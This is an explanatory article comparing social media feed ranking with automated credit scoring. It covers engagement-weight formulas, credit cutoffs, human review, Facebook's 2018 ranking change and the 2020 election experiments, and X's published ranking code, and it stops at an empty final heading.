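# Social media feeds and automated credit decisions: machines that choose for people without human review

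## Ranking, scoring and the place of human review

A ranking system, also known in law as a recommender system, is software that selects and orders the posts a social media user sees. A credit score is a number representing the estimated chance that a person will repay. Many lenders feed such scores into automated underwriting, software that checks a loan application against a risk model and a set of rules and returns a recommendation or a decision. Ranking and credit scoring developed in separate industries under separate laws. But in both, a machine makes a choice about a particular person, such as which posts she sees or whether she gets a car loan, and usually no employee has looked at her case when the choice takes effect.

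There are exceptions. Lenders send some applications to staff, and platforms employ people who write content rules, rate posts and hear appeals. Human review here means that a person examines the individual case and can change the outcome. This excludes a clerk who reads out the computer's refusal over the phone and an engineer who tunes the model, though the engineer's work may affect far more people.

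### From editors and loan officers to formulas

A newspaper editor chooses one front page for all readers, but on Facebook and Twitter in the 2000s, each user chose which accounts to follow and saw what they posted. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* compares this to subscribing to a set of newspapers. By 2010, Facebook was ordering posts with a formula named EdgeRank. Its engineers manually set how much a photo counted relative to a text update and how to measure a user's closeness to the poster, and newer posts tended to rank higher. Machine learning later replaced EdgeRank. Twitter stayed close to a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, until 2016. TikTok, which launched that year, relies very little on users following accounts.

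Lending took longer to change. *Fairness and Accountability for Algorithms in Financial Services* (Wrapp and Maurer, 2020) starts in 1841, when a New York silk wholesaler founded the Mercantile Agency. Its network of attorneys sent in reports, many of them rumour, on the capital, capacity and character of potential customers. A 1941 study by the National Bureau of Economic Research used statistics on 7,200 loans to identify good risks, and advised lenders to use its formulas as a supplement to judgment. Bill Fair and Earl Isaac founded the firm behind the FICO score in the 1950s, yet many lenders still relied on "gut feel" in the late 1990s. Human judgment had also led to discrimination. Federal housing appraisers denied government-backed loans to buyers in Boyle Heights, a racially mixed district of Los Angeles, because of the races of the people who lived there. But *The Scored Society*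 (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) cites the economist Amar Bhidé's argument that a single nationwide score reduced the variety in local loan officers' judgments, so that lenders everywhere failed in the same way when the economy worsened.

### What a feed and a credit model have in common

Both systems collect data about people, predict what a person will do, and turn the predictions into a score. A feed then sorts posts by score, while a lender sets a cutoff and either refuses applications that score below it or sends them to a person. Automatically using someone's data to predict her behaviour, interests or reliability is called profiling.

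Facebook's feed draws on posts from a user's friends, Pages and groups. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a description the company updated in June 2026, the system leaves out posts flagged for breaking the rules and runs a lightweight model that keeps roughly 500 of the rest. Further models predict, among other things, whether the user will scroll past a post, follow a link out of Facebook or open the list of people who liked it. These predictions use small details of behaviour, such as how many seconds the user has spent on status updates in the past fourteen days or how often in a week they have scrolled past the same friend's posts.

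A traditional credit score uses far fewer inputs. Wrapp and Maurer list payment history, the accounts a person owns, the length of their credit history, the mix of credit types and any new credit. Citron and Pasquale divide scoring into gathering the data, calculating the score, passing it on and using it in a decision. Meta does everything in-house, but a credit bureau can do the first three steps and a bank the fourth, so an applicant with a complaint may first have to find out which company made the mistake.

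Social media feeds and credit models both predict what a person will do from how similar people have behaved. Engineers train a feed's models on past engagement, such as whether users liked, replied to, shared or watched a post, and the models estimate how similar users have treated similar posts. A credit model estimates how people with files like the applicant's have repaid.

### The weighted engagement formula

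A feed has to combine several predictions into one number before it can sort items. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, found that every major news and social media recommender they had public information about uses the same core method, which is to multiply the probability of each action by a weight and add up the results.

score = weight(like) × P(like) + weight(reply) × P(reply) + weight(report) × P(report) + …

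Here P(like) is the predicted probability that this user will like this post. Actions that signal annoyance get negative weights. X, formerly Twitter, lists fifteen predicted actions for its For You feed, and blocking, muting and reporting all count against a post.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. A user could see either a friend's holiday photo or a neighbour's angry post about parking. A like has a weight of 1, a reply 3 and a report −20. Someone at the company then raises the reply weight to 10.

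| Post (invented) | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score, reply weight 3 | Score, reply weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Parking complaint | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.09 | 0.37 |

With the lower weight, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.21 and comes first. With the higher weight, the parking complaint scores 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.37 and comes first instead. The order flips when the reply weight passes 7, although the user, the posts and the predictions stay the same. The company could also keep the reply weight at 10 and return the photo to the top by raising the penalty for a report far enough above 50.

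Real formulas have more terms. Thorburn and colleagues describe extra penalties for posts that look like low-quality news, and a later re-ranking step that breaks up runs of similar items. Without that step, one political story could fill the screen, because the formula scores each post on its own. The probabilities in the example are also higher than is typical. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1 per cent of the posts recommended to them, and TikTok users with a little over 5 per cent. Such predictions are useful to a platform across many users and posts, even though each is a weak guide to whether a particular user will engage with a particular post.

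### The logistic score and the cutoff

A lender needs a yes or a no. One standard way to get there is a logistic model, which adds up points for the facts in a file and then squeezes the total, z, into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a probability of one half, and higher totals creep towards 1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lender's model is

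z = 3.0 + 0.1 × (years of credit history) − 1.5 × (share of credit limit in use) − 0.8 × (late payments in the past two years)

An applicant has five years of history, uses 40 per cent of her limit and has paid late once. Her total is 3.0 + 0.5 − 0.6 − 0.8 = 2.1, so her estimated chance of repaying is 0.891. The lender's cutoff is 0.90, and it refuses her. (Lenders often work with points on a scale instead of a probability. FICO scores run from 300 to 850.)

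Even if the estimate is accurate, the applicant may be someone who would have repaid. Of 1,000 people with her total, about 891 would repay, but the lender rejects all 1,000 to avoid the 109 who would not.

A lender that uses a cutoff makes two kinds of error. It refuses some people who would have repaid and accepts some who go on to default. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 applicants, 915 would repay and 85 would not.

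| Cutoff (invented) | Applicants refused | Refused, but would have repaid | Accepted, then default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 430 | 15 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 245 | 30 |
| 0.85 | 100 | 70 | 55 |

Lowering the cutoff from 0.90 to 0.85 brings in 175 more people who repay and 25 more who default. With this model and these data, the lender can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Its choice of cutoff depends on money. If a default costs nine times what a repaid loan earns, a loan breaks even when p = 9 × (1 − p), or p = 0.90. The lower cutoff then loses money, because the lender gains 175 units and loses 225. This calculation counts the harm of refusal to the 245 people who would have repaid only as profit the lender did not make.

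The machine's choices also limit what anyone can learn from them. A lender sees which of its borrowers default but never finds out which refused applicants would have repaid. Similarly, a platform cannot observe how a user would have responded to a post it did not show them.

The data used in automated credit decisions can also be unreliable. Citron and Pasquale cite a roughly twenty-year-old analysis of 500,000 credit files, in which 29 per cent of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three US bureaus. An applicant near a cutoff could qualify with one bureau's score and be rejected with another's.

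### What people decide, and what nobody looks at

People make large choices in both systems, including what the objective is, though they are removed from the people affected. A platform may want revenue, or contented users who come back next year, but nobody can measure what one post contributes to either. Platforms use engagement as a stand-in because they can measure it immediately for every post they display. They also have a commercial reason, according to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, because time spent and return visits represent attention they can sell to advertisers.

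The choice of stand-in affects what users see. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, which led to many lurid thumbnails, and then switched to expected watch time. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* explored ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This ranking contained fewer angry and partisan tweets than the engagement-based one, but may also have reinforced echo chambers.

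Staff may set the weights in a ranking formula by hand, vary them by user, or let software search for the weights that best serve an overriding measure such as retention, in which case people choose the measure but not the weights. For years outsiders could only guess at the values. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Twitter's 2023 release was the first time a major platform published its engagement formula. In August 2026, X released much more code, including the parameters for weighting different signals, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

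In a logistic credit model, past loans normally determine the weights, but people choose which facts to include. US rules bar some facts, including race and sex. Even a permitted fact can harm one group disproportionately, whether or not anyone meant it to, which lawyers call disparate impact. Citron and Pasquale give the example of a model that lowers scores for migratory or low-paid service work, which would have this effect if most of those workers belong to racial minorities. People also set the cutoff. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that back much of the US mortgage market, announced that a loan needed a score of at least 660 to count as prime, which made a borrower with a score of 655 "subprime".

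None of these choices involves looking at an individual case. Even EdgeRank's hand-set values applied to photos or events in general, never to a particular post or user. Feeds make too many choices for staff to check each one. By the Knight First Amendment Institute's rough estimate, someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day leaves a record of more than half a million videos in four years. A lender makes far fewer decisions per customer, so when no person reads a loan file, the reasons are probably cost and speed.

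### Three places for human review

A person can intervene before the decision takes effect. A lender could send everyone within a few points of the cutoff, including the applicant at 0.891, to an underwriter, who might learn that this applicant's late payment fell during a week in hospital and reverse the machine's recommendation. Citron and Pasquale borrow terms for this from the debate over autonomous weapons. With a human "in the loop", the machine acts only on a person's command; with a human "on the loop", it acts by itself while someone who can override it monitors it; with a human "out of the loop", it acts with no human input. The difference matters in EU data protection law, which gives people particular protection against solely automated decisions, meaning those in which no person plays a meaningful part in the individual case.

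Review on appeal costs less, because staff look only at the cases in which somebody objects. But it corrects only wrongful refusals, since applicants whom the lender wrongly accepted will not complain. An appeal also depends on the person knowing that something happened. A refused borrower knows, but a reader doesn't know about a post she never saw, and its author may not know that it was hidden from her. In a simulation by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cutting the chance that users saw a post by 20 per cent reduced its reach tenfold, which to the author looks much like bad luck.

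The third place for human review is the system as a whole. Citron and Pasquale wanted the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to have the datasets, source code and programmers' notes of credit-scoring systems, and to run invented applicants through them to look for bias and arbitrary results. This testing can expose a disparate impact that no single file would reveal, since each refusal may look reasonable by itself, but it will not get the applicant at 0.891 her loan. Putting a person in any of these places does not guarantee better decisions, so evidence is needed on whether reviewers improve on the machine.

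### Notice, explanation and contest

To use an appeal, a person needs notice that a decision went against her and that a score or ranking played a part in it, an explanation of the decision, and a way to contest the facts or the result before someone who can change them. She may get one of these without the others. A letter with only the word "declined" gives her notice without explanation, and a full account of the model is little use if she has nobody to send her objection to.

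US credit law partly addresses each of these. A lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms must send an adverse action notice stating its reasons, and those reasons must accurately describe factors it scored. But Citron and Pasquale object that the standard phrases, such as "too many revolving accounts", also appear for people with high scores, and that the law does not require scorers to state how much each factor mattered. For the invented applicant, "share of credit limit in use" would be a true reason, but it would help her more to learn that she would have passed if she had used less than about 33 per cent of her limit. Citron and Pasquale proposed software that would let consumers try out such changes, if necessary on old versions of the scoring model.

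Consumers can contest some parts of the process but not others. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets them inspect their credit records and demand corrections. If the late payment was somebody else's, removing it would raise the applicant from 0.891 to 0.948, well above the cutoff. If the record is right but she thinks the penalty for one late payment is absurd, the Act doesn't let her see how a bureau turns her history into a score, because that method is a trade secret.

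The industry defends secrecy by arguing that people would game a formula they could read. Citron and Pasquale partly agree, conceding that if everyone knew four credit accounts was the ideal number, desperate borrowers would arrange to have four. But they answer that most signals in a credit file are hard to fake, unlike the links that website owners manufacture to climb search results, and that keeping a formula from the public is no reason to keep it from a regulator. The first point seems right for payment history, which a borrower can improve only by paying, but weaker for the number of accounts.

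Social media users mostly get controls over their feeds instead of appeals. Facebook users can hide a post, ask to see more or less of its kind, or switch to a feed of accounts they follow with the newest posts first. These controls change what they see next, but nobody reviews whether the earlier ranking was wrong. In August 2026, X announced a tool that lets people who have posted at least ten times in the past month see whether its systems have labeled their account or posts.

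## Facebook's News Feed: the 2018 change of weights and the 2020 election experiments

In January 2018 Facebook changed the weights in its News Feed, the scroll of posts where people spend most of their time on the site. Internal documents leaked in 2021 list the new weights and record what the company's staff thought of the results. During the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook let outside academics alter the feeds of tens of thousands of consenting users. Much of the argument about whether the feed divides people depends on the difference between the 2018 change, which reached everybody at once, and these experiments, which involved a tiny share of users.

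### The goal and the points

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the feed would favour what friends and family shared and show less from publishers and brands, according to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). He called the new goal "meaningful social interactions". In a post quoted in Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook overhauls news feed to prioritise family and friends*, Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, said the company would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and rank those higher. Zuckerberg cited research that passive consumption, especially of video, was worse for well-being than contact with other people. He expected people to spend less time on the site.

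Facebook also had a less public reason. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, drew on the leaked documents for The Wall Street Journal and found that comments, likes and reshares (posts that users pass on to their own friends or followers) had all declined through 2017. Posts about people's own lives had been falling for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. An employee gave both motives in an internal training video, speaking of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and adding that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

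To measure meaningful interaction, Facebook assigned points to each kind of action. A like was worth one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text was worth five, and a significant comment, a message or a fuller reshare was worth 30. Multipliers then raised or lowered the total depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. If these points serve as the weights in the engagement formula, a 1 per cent chance that a user will write a significant comment on a post counts as much as a 30 per cent chance that she will like it.

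In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive material was spreading while its videos and its articles on animals and self-care struggled. His example was a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. At 30 points each, those comments would equal 480,000 likes, before any multipliers. The points depended on the kind of interaction and not on its tone, so this could happen without anyone at Facebook wanting to promote anger.

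The change worked by the company's own measures. Time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but tests in August 2018 showed that the new ranking had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people who used the site each day.

### What the staff found

Facebook's researchers found that the change had benefits, because posts from close connections were more trustworthy and users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse. The researchers blamed much of this on reshares, which they found contained an inordinate amount of misinformation, toxicity and violent content.

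They also reported that people who posted for a living had adapted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 per cent. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that has become more negative has a reason to blame Facebook. Peretti had a reason too, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13 per cent in the first half of 2018. Still, parties in several countries described the same incentive, which is what you would expect from the points.

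Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click the angry-face emoji to show that they disliked something, but those clicks made Facebook show similar posts more often. In *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, published in The Washington Post, Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported that staff had warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, low-quality news and anti-vaccine posts.

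Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline singled out anger when the higher weight applied to all five new emojis. The numbers partly support this. An internal document from 2020 lists 429 million angry clicks a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions. At five points each, that is about 2 billion points for anger and 55 billion for love, so across the whole site the emoji weight mostly rewarded posts that drew love reactions. It still helped bad posts because the angry clicks were concentrated on them. The 30 points for a comment may well have done more harm than the points for an angry reaction, though the documents do not separate the two effects.

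Facebook also penalized posts it judged harmful, typically by cutting their scores in half. Some of these penalties failed because a post's score could be so high that half of it still put the post at the top of the feed. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion.

### Which weights Facebook changed

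Facebook staff proposed reducing the weight of the angry reaction several times in 2019, but the company left the weights unchanged each time. By September 2020, the angry reaction had a weight of zero.

| Weight relative to a like | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

After the last change, company data scientists found that users got less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and according to one document, users were as active as before. Facebook adjusted other weights in the same period, so the improvement may not be due to the angry face alone. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each and which people had used to game the ranking. The results still suggest that Facebook could have improved the feed much earlier without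 losing much user activity.

Facebook's ranking gave extra weight to posts that it predicted people would share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for political and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook reduced it for both categories in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other posts. By her account of a meeting with Zuckerberg, he was open to a test, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was Facebook's meaningful interactions metric. In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content.

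Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," and added that some partisan divisions had been growing since long before the platform existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that a dedicated team worked to limit this. Spokeswoman Dani Lever said the company was still working to reduce the distribution of content that creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions.

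The leaked documents are good evidence of what the weights were and what staff believed, but weaker evidence that the ranking changed anyone's politics, because Facebook changed the feed for everyone, which left few people for comparison.

### Three altered feeds in 2020

An experiment can supply that comparison. For the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, Meta's researchers worked with academics led by Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker. According to CJR's *Meta let researchers study whether it stokes polarization. The results were polarizing* (2023), Meta put in $20 million but did not pay the academics. The academics registered their analysis plans in advance and had the final say over the papers. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, an outside professor who observed the project, judged the studies rigorous but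 said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

Three of the trials changed how the feed worked. Each ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and randomly assigned consenting users to either an altered feed or a control group that kept the usual ranking. Users answered surveys before and after the election on 3 November.

Andrew Guess and colleagues, writing in *Science*, tested a chronological feed on more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram. People given this feed spent much less time on both platforms and moved some of that time to competitors, using TikTok 36 per cent more and YouTube 20 per cent more. On Facebook, the chronological feed cut their exposure to uncivil content by almost half. It also increased the share of content from sources the researchers classed as untrustworthy by over two-thirds, from about 3 per cent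 in the usual feed. A likely explanation is that a chronological feed removes the ranking's penalties as well as its boosts.

A second team removed every reshared post from some users' Facebook feeds. It recruited from the 193,880 people who had agreed to join the project, 1.3 per cent of those who saw the invitation. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that people without reshares saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. Their knowledge of current events was also about 0.07 standard deviations lower, although the researchers were unsure whether this would hold for all Facebook users.

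Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, the feed gave a lower rank to all posts, political or not, from friends, groups and Pages that a Facebook classifier placed on the user's own political side. The researchers used the strongest penalty that would not leave some people with a nearly empty feed. On a typical day, the average person in this group saw 92 posts from like-minded sources, compared with 143 in the control group. The treated users became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

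| Facebook feed | From like-minded sources | From the other political side | Time on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% | |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | Much less |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% | About 5% less |
| Like-minded posts pushed down | 36.2% | 27.9% | No significant change |

### Small effects and how small

None of the three altered feeds had a significant effect on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The researchers also found no significant changes in people's positions on political issues.

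"No significant effect" means only that any effect was too small to distinguish from chance in the trial. Cunningham (2023), an economist, calculated that the margin of error on affective polarization was about 0.03 standard deviations either way in each of the three trials. A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.03 standard deviations would move someone from the middle to about the 51st percentile. The trials were therefore precise enough to rule out a large short-term effect on the average participant.

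Nyhan and colleagues tested eight attitudes, including how extreme people's ideology was and whether they believed false claims about election misconduct. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, on whether people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056 and less precise. Across all eight, the researchers confidently ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile. None of the 272 estimates for particular subgroups, such as people with low digital literacy, was significant.

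They suggest that politics is too small a part of Facebook for the feed to matter much. Political posts made up 6.9 per cent of what the median user saw, and people also hear about politics from friends and television. In a bitter presidential race, many users had probably already made up their minds.

Meta drew a bolder conclusion from the results. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, wrote that they added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization. Several of the researchers objected, as did Wagner and officials at *Science*, which had titled its print package "Wired to Split". Meta asked the journal to add a question mark to the title, but it refused. Clegg's sentence is defensible if "little evidence" means that these trials found none, but many readers would take it to mean that the platforms had been cleared.

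### The emergency changes

The control group's feed also changed during the study. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, many meant to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the paper on the chronological feed did not report these measures, and that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation.

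They used a separate dataset from Meta to count views of news links from over a thousand outlets. The share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24 per cent lower from 3 November 2020 to early March 2021 than at other times. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

By a rough calculation, the emergency measures could explain almost half of that gap. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the ranked feed's share was 59. If the measures lowered the ranked feed's share by 24 per cent throughout the trial and did not affect the chronological feed, the ranked feed's share would have been about 78 without them, which is 22 per cent below the chronological feed's instead of 41. The true correction could be smaller, because the drop that Bagchi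 and colleagues measured covers only the last seven weeks of a thirteen-week trial. It could also be larger because, as they note, a surge of election falsehoods may have hidden part of the measures' effect. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently. Without the measures, the ranked feed would probably still have had a smaller share of untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but the size of the gap in the trial is weak evidence of its size in an ordinary month.

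*Science* published the criticism in September 2024 with an editorial and a reply from the original authors. They had already acknowledged in their paper that the results might differ if they had tested a different alternative to Facebook's ranking. Bagchi and colleagues objected instead that the baseline, Facebook's ranking, had itself changed. According to Courthouse News, Wagner told the journal's editor that Facebook had disclosed the changes publicly but that the research team had not discussed them much.

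If the control group was using an unusually cautious version of the ranking, then finding no difference in polarization between that group and the one with a chronological feed is also weaker evidence about the 2018 ranking. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because Meta has not made public the timing or effect of most of the 63 measures. Some employees claim that Meta later withdrew the measures for the sake of growth.

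### What three months can and cannot show

The trials provide good evidence on a narrow question. If one adult's feed changes in the autumn of an election year while everybody else's stays the same, her feelings about the two parties will probably not shift much within a few weeks. These results are evidence against a politician's promise that switching to chronological feeds would quickly calm voters down.

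The 2020 experiments provide much less evidence about how the feed affected people over the previous decade. If Facebook had influenced someone's views over ten years of use, three months of a different feed might not undo that influence. A later trial on X found that switching the ranked feed on had political effects that switching it off did not reverse. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot capture cumulative effects. They add that showing people more like-minded content might increase polarization more than showing them less would reduce it, but they chose not to test an increase for ethical reasons.

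The experiments also could not change what anyone posted. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States, and the trial on like-minded sources altered the feeds of about one in 20,000 of them, too few for any political party to rewrite its posts. Yet the most worrying claim in the leaked documents is that parties did rewrite their posts once the ranking changed for everyone. If so, both the treatment and control groups saw the angrier posts, and comparing the groups would miss the effect. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* raises the same objection to the chronological trial, and David Garcia, a professor at the University of Konstanz, made a related one when he called polarization "a collective phenomenon". Participants' friends also kept their usual feeds, so a participant with a chronological feed still saw posts that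 the ranking had first shown to her friends.

Cunningham estimates that the trials cut a person's exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15 per cent, and that people answered the surveys after an average of only six weeks. Allowing for this and for effects that pass between people, his rough guess is that the total influence of social media could be 10 or 20 times the effect measured in the trials. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations, too small for the trials to detect reliably, would then become 0.3 to 0.6. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 1.1 standard deviations in forty years, so a tiny effect in a trial could be consistent with a large effect on a country.

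Cunningham nonetheless doubts that social media is the main cause of polarization, which had been rising for twenty years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, it rose fastest among the groups least likely to be online. Other countries with the same platforms show no consistent trend. This evidence seems a better reason for doubt than the 2020 trials.

In another part of the 2020 project, researchers paid some users to leave Facebook for the six weeks before the election. This is a stronger test than changing the feed, but it also removes much besides the ranking. Affective polarization fell by 0.031 standard deviations, which was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. People who left knew less about the news but may have been slightly better at telling true stories from false ones.

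Later work has not settled the matter. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) notes that, of the earlier large trials that changed what people saw, some had decreased polarization, some had increased it and some had no effect. The newest paper from the 2020 project, published in *Science Advances* in July 2026, tested removing sources that repeatedly post falsehoods. Most users rarely saw such sources, and removing them did not measurably change anyone's beliefs. A misinformation researcher, writing for the University of Technology Sydney in *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), warned that technology companies might use the study to exonerate themselves.

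### Meta's ranking now

Meta still ranks the Facebook feed by predicted engagement, but it has changed how it treats politics. From 2021 it showed people less political content, partly because users said in surveys that they wanted less. In January 2025 it announced that it would reverse this and rank political posts from the people and Pages a user follows more like any other post, using signals such as what the user likes and views. It would also recommend more political content to people who seemed to want it. Users who often engage with political posts can therefore expect to see more of them unless they change their settings, an arrangement that none of the 2020 trials tested.

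## X's For You feed: published code and measured political effects

X has been easier to study than Facebook, whose ranking weights outsiders know only from a leak and whose feeds academics could alter in 2020 only with Meta's cooperation. X has published large parts of its ranking code. In 2023 it also let every user choose between a ranked feed, For You, and a chronological one, Following, so researchers could pay people to use one or the other without X's permission. The code shows the steps of the ranking much more clearly than it shows which posts end up on top. An experiment on almost 5,000 users provided some of that missing evidence and found that the ranked feed moved some political opinions to the right, but X has since replaced the version of the ranking that the experiment tested.

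### The hand-built system of 2023

Twitter first published its ranking code on 31 March 2023, about five months after Elon Musk bought the company. Musk said that anyone could now determine "with reasonable accuracy" what the feed would probably show. Engineers had decided what each of the system's many parts should calculate. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced a later version from September 2025, with about 615,000 lines of code. When a user opened For You, the software gathered some 1,700 posts, discarded any older than 48 hours, and attached facts, called features, about the post, its author and the viewer. One feature was a reputation score from 0 to 100, based on who followed whom, and verified accounts got the largest possible head start in the calculation. Another part sorted about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities of interest. The old system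 had hundreds of hand-made features, according to the newsletter post *X just open sourced its algorithm*.

A machine-learning model used the features to predict how the viewer would respond to each post, and the weighted engagement formula turned these predictions into a score. A file that accompanied the 2023 code gave the weights. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with, and about −369 for a report. With these weights, a 1 per cent chance of a reply was worth as much as a 27 per cent chance of a like, and a 0.1 per cent chance of a report cancelled out about a 74 per cent chance of a like.

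The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the large weight on negative feedback because it let users improve their feeds by marking posts they didn't want. But the institute pointed out that platforms change their weights often, so the list of weights would be useful only while Twitter kept it up to date.

The 2023 code also favoured paying customers. The blue checkmark used to mean that Twitter had confirmed an account as authentic and notable, but under Musk anyone could buy one with a subscription. Bekavac and Mayer found that the code multiplied a paying author's scores by four for viewers who followed the author and by two for viewers who did not. If a viewer followed two people and only one of them paid, the paying author's post would come first even if the model had rated the other post three times as high. In the 2025 code, these multipliers were either gone or in parts that no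 longer ran. The ranking model still received the author's checkmark status as an input, but outsiders cannot tell how much it affected the ranking.

### One model in place of many parts

In January 2026, X published code for a rewritten system. Musk had promised to repeat the release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Large updates came much less often, on 15 May and 13 August.

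The main component of the new system is Phoenix, which X adapted from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's company xAI. Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. A transformer takes in a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, and learns which items in it help to predict something else. Phoenix takes in the sequence of a user's past likes, replies, shares and other actions, and predicts how the user would respond to each new post.

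When a user opens For You, the software fetches this history and the list of accounts she follows. It then collects posts from two sources. A store named Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from followed accounts. Phoenix finds the rest by searching posts from the whole platform. Running the full ranking model on every post each time someone opened the app would take too much computing, so Phoenix uses one network to convert the user's history into a list of numbers and another to convert each post into a list of the same length. It then looks for posts whose lists match the user's.

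The search measures the match between a user and a post with a dot product, which multiplies the numbers in the same position in their lists and adds up the results. Suppose a user's list is (0.9, 0.2), a football post's is (0.8, 0.1) and an opera post's is (0.1, 0.9). The football post gets 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 and the opera post gets 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, so the football post is more likely to reach the next stage. Real lists are much longer. A small version of Phoenix that X announced in May uses 256 numbers. Training sets these numbers, so nobody decides that one position stands for football and another for opera, and a person who reads them usually cannot tell why the search picked a post.

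Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts she has already seen, paid posts she cannot open, and posts from accounts she has blocked or muted. For each remaining post, Phoenix predicts how likely she is to take each of fifteen actions, and a separate scorer combines these probabilities using the weighted engagement formula.

Phoenix compares each post with the user's history but cannot compare the posts with each other. A post's score therefore doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, so X can store and reuse it. Phoenix also cannot detect when one author has written half of the best-scoring posts, so a later step lowers the scores of posts from repeated authors. Another step adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The software then sorts the posts by final score, keeps the top ones, and checks once more for deleted posts, spam, violence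 and gore.

Some items on the screen bypass the ranking. Aras, in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, found that the software inserts advertisements, prompts and suggested accounts to follow into the ranked list, and can pin a particular post to the top.

X wrote that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. This seems fair for how Phoenix makes its predictions but goes too far for the feed, because people at X still choose the filters, the weights and the adjustments for repeated and unfamiliar authors. Aras also found a step that guesses the user's gender and attaches a confidence level to the guess. Another service, Grox, rates posts for quality and "slop", and gives replies a score from 0 to 3. The released files do not show what X does with the gender guess or where the reply scores have an effect.

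### What an outsider can check

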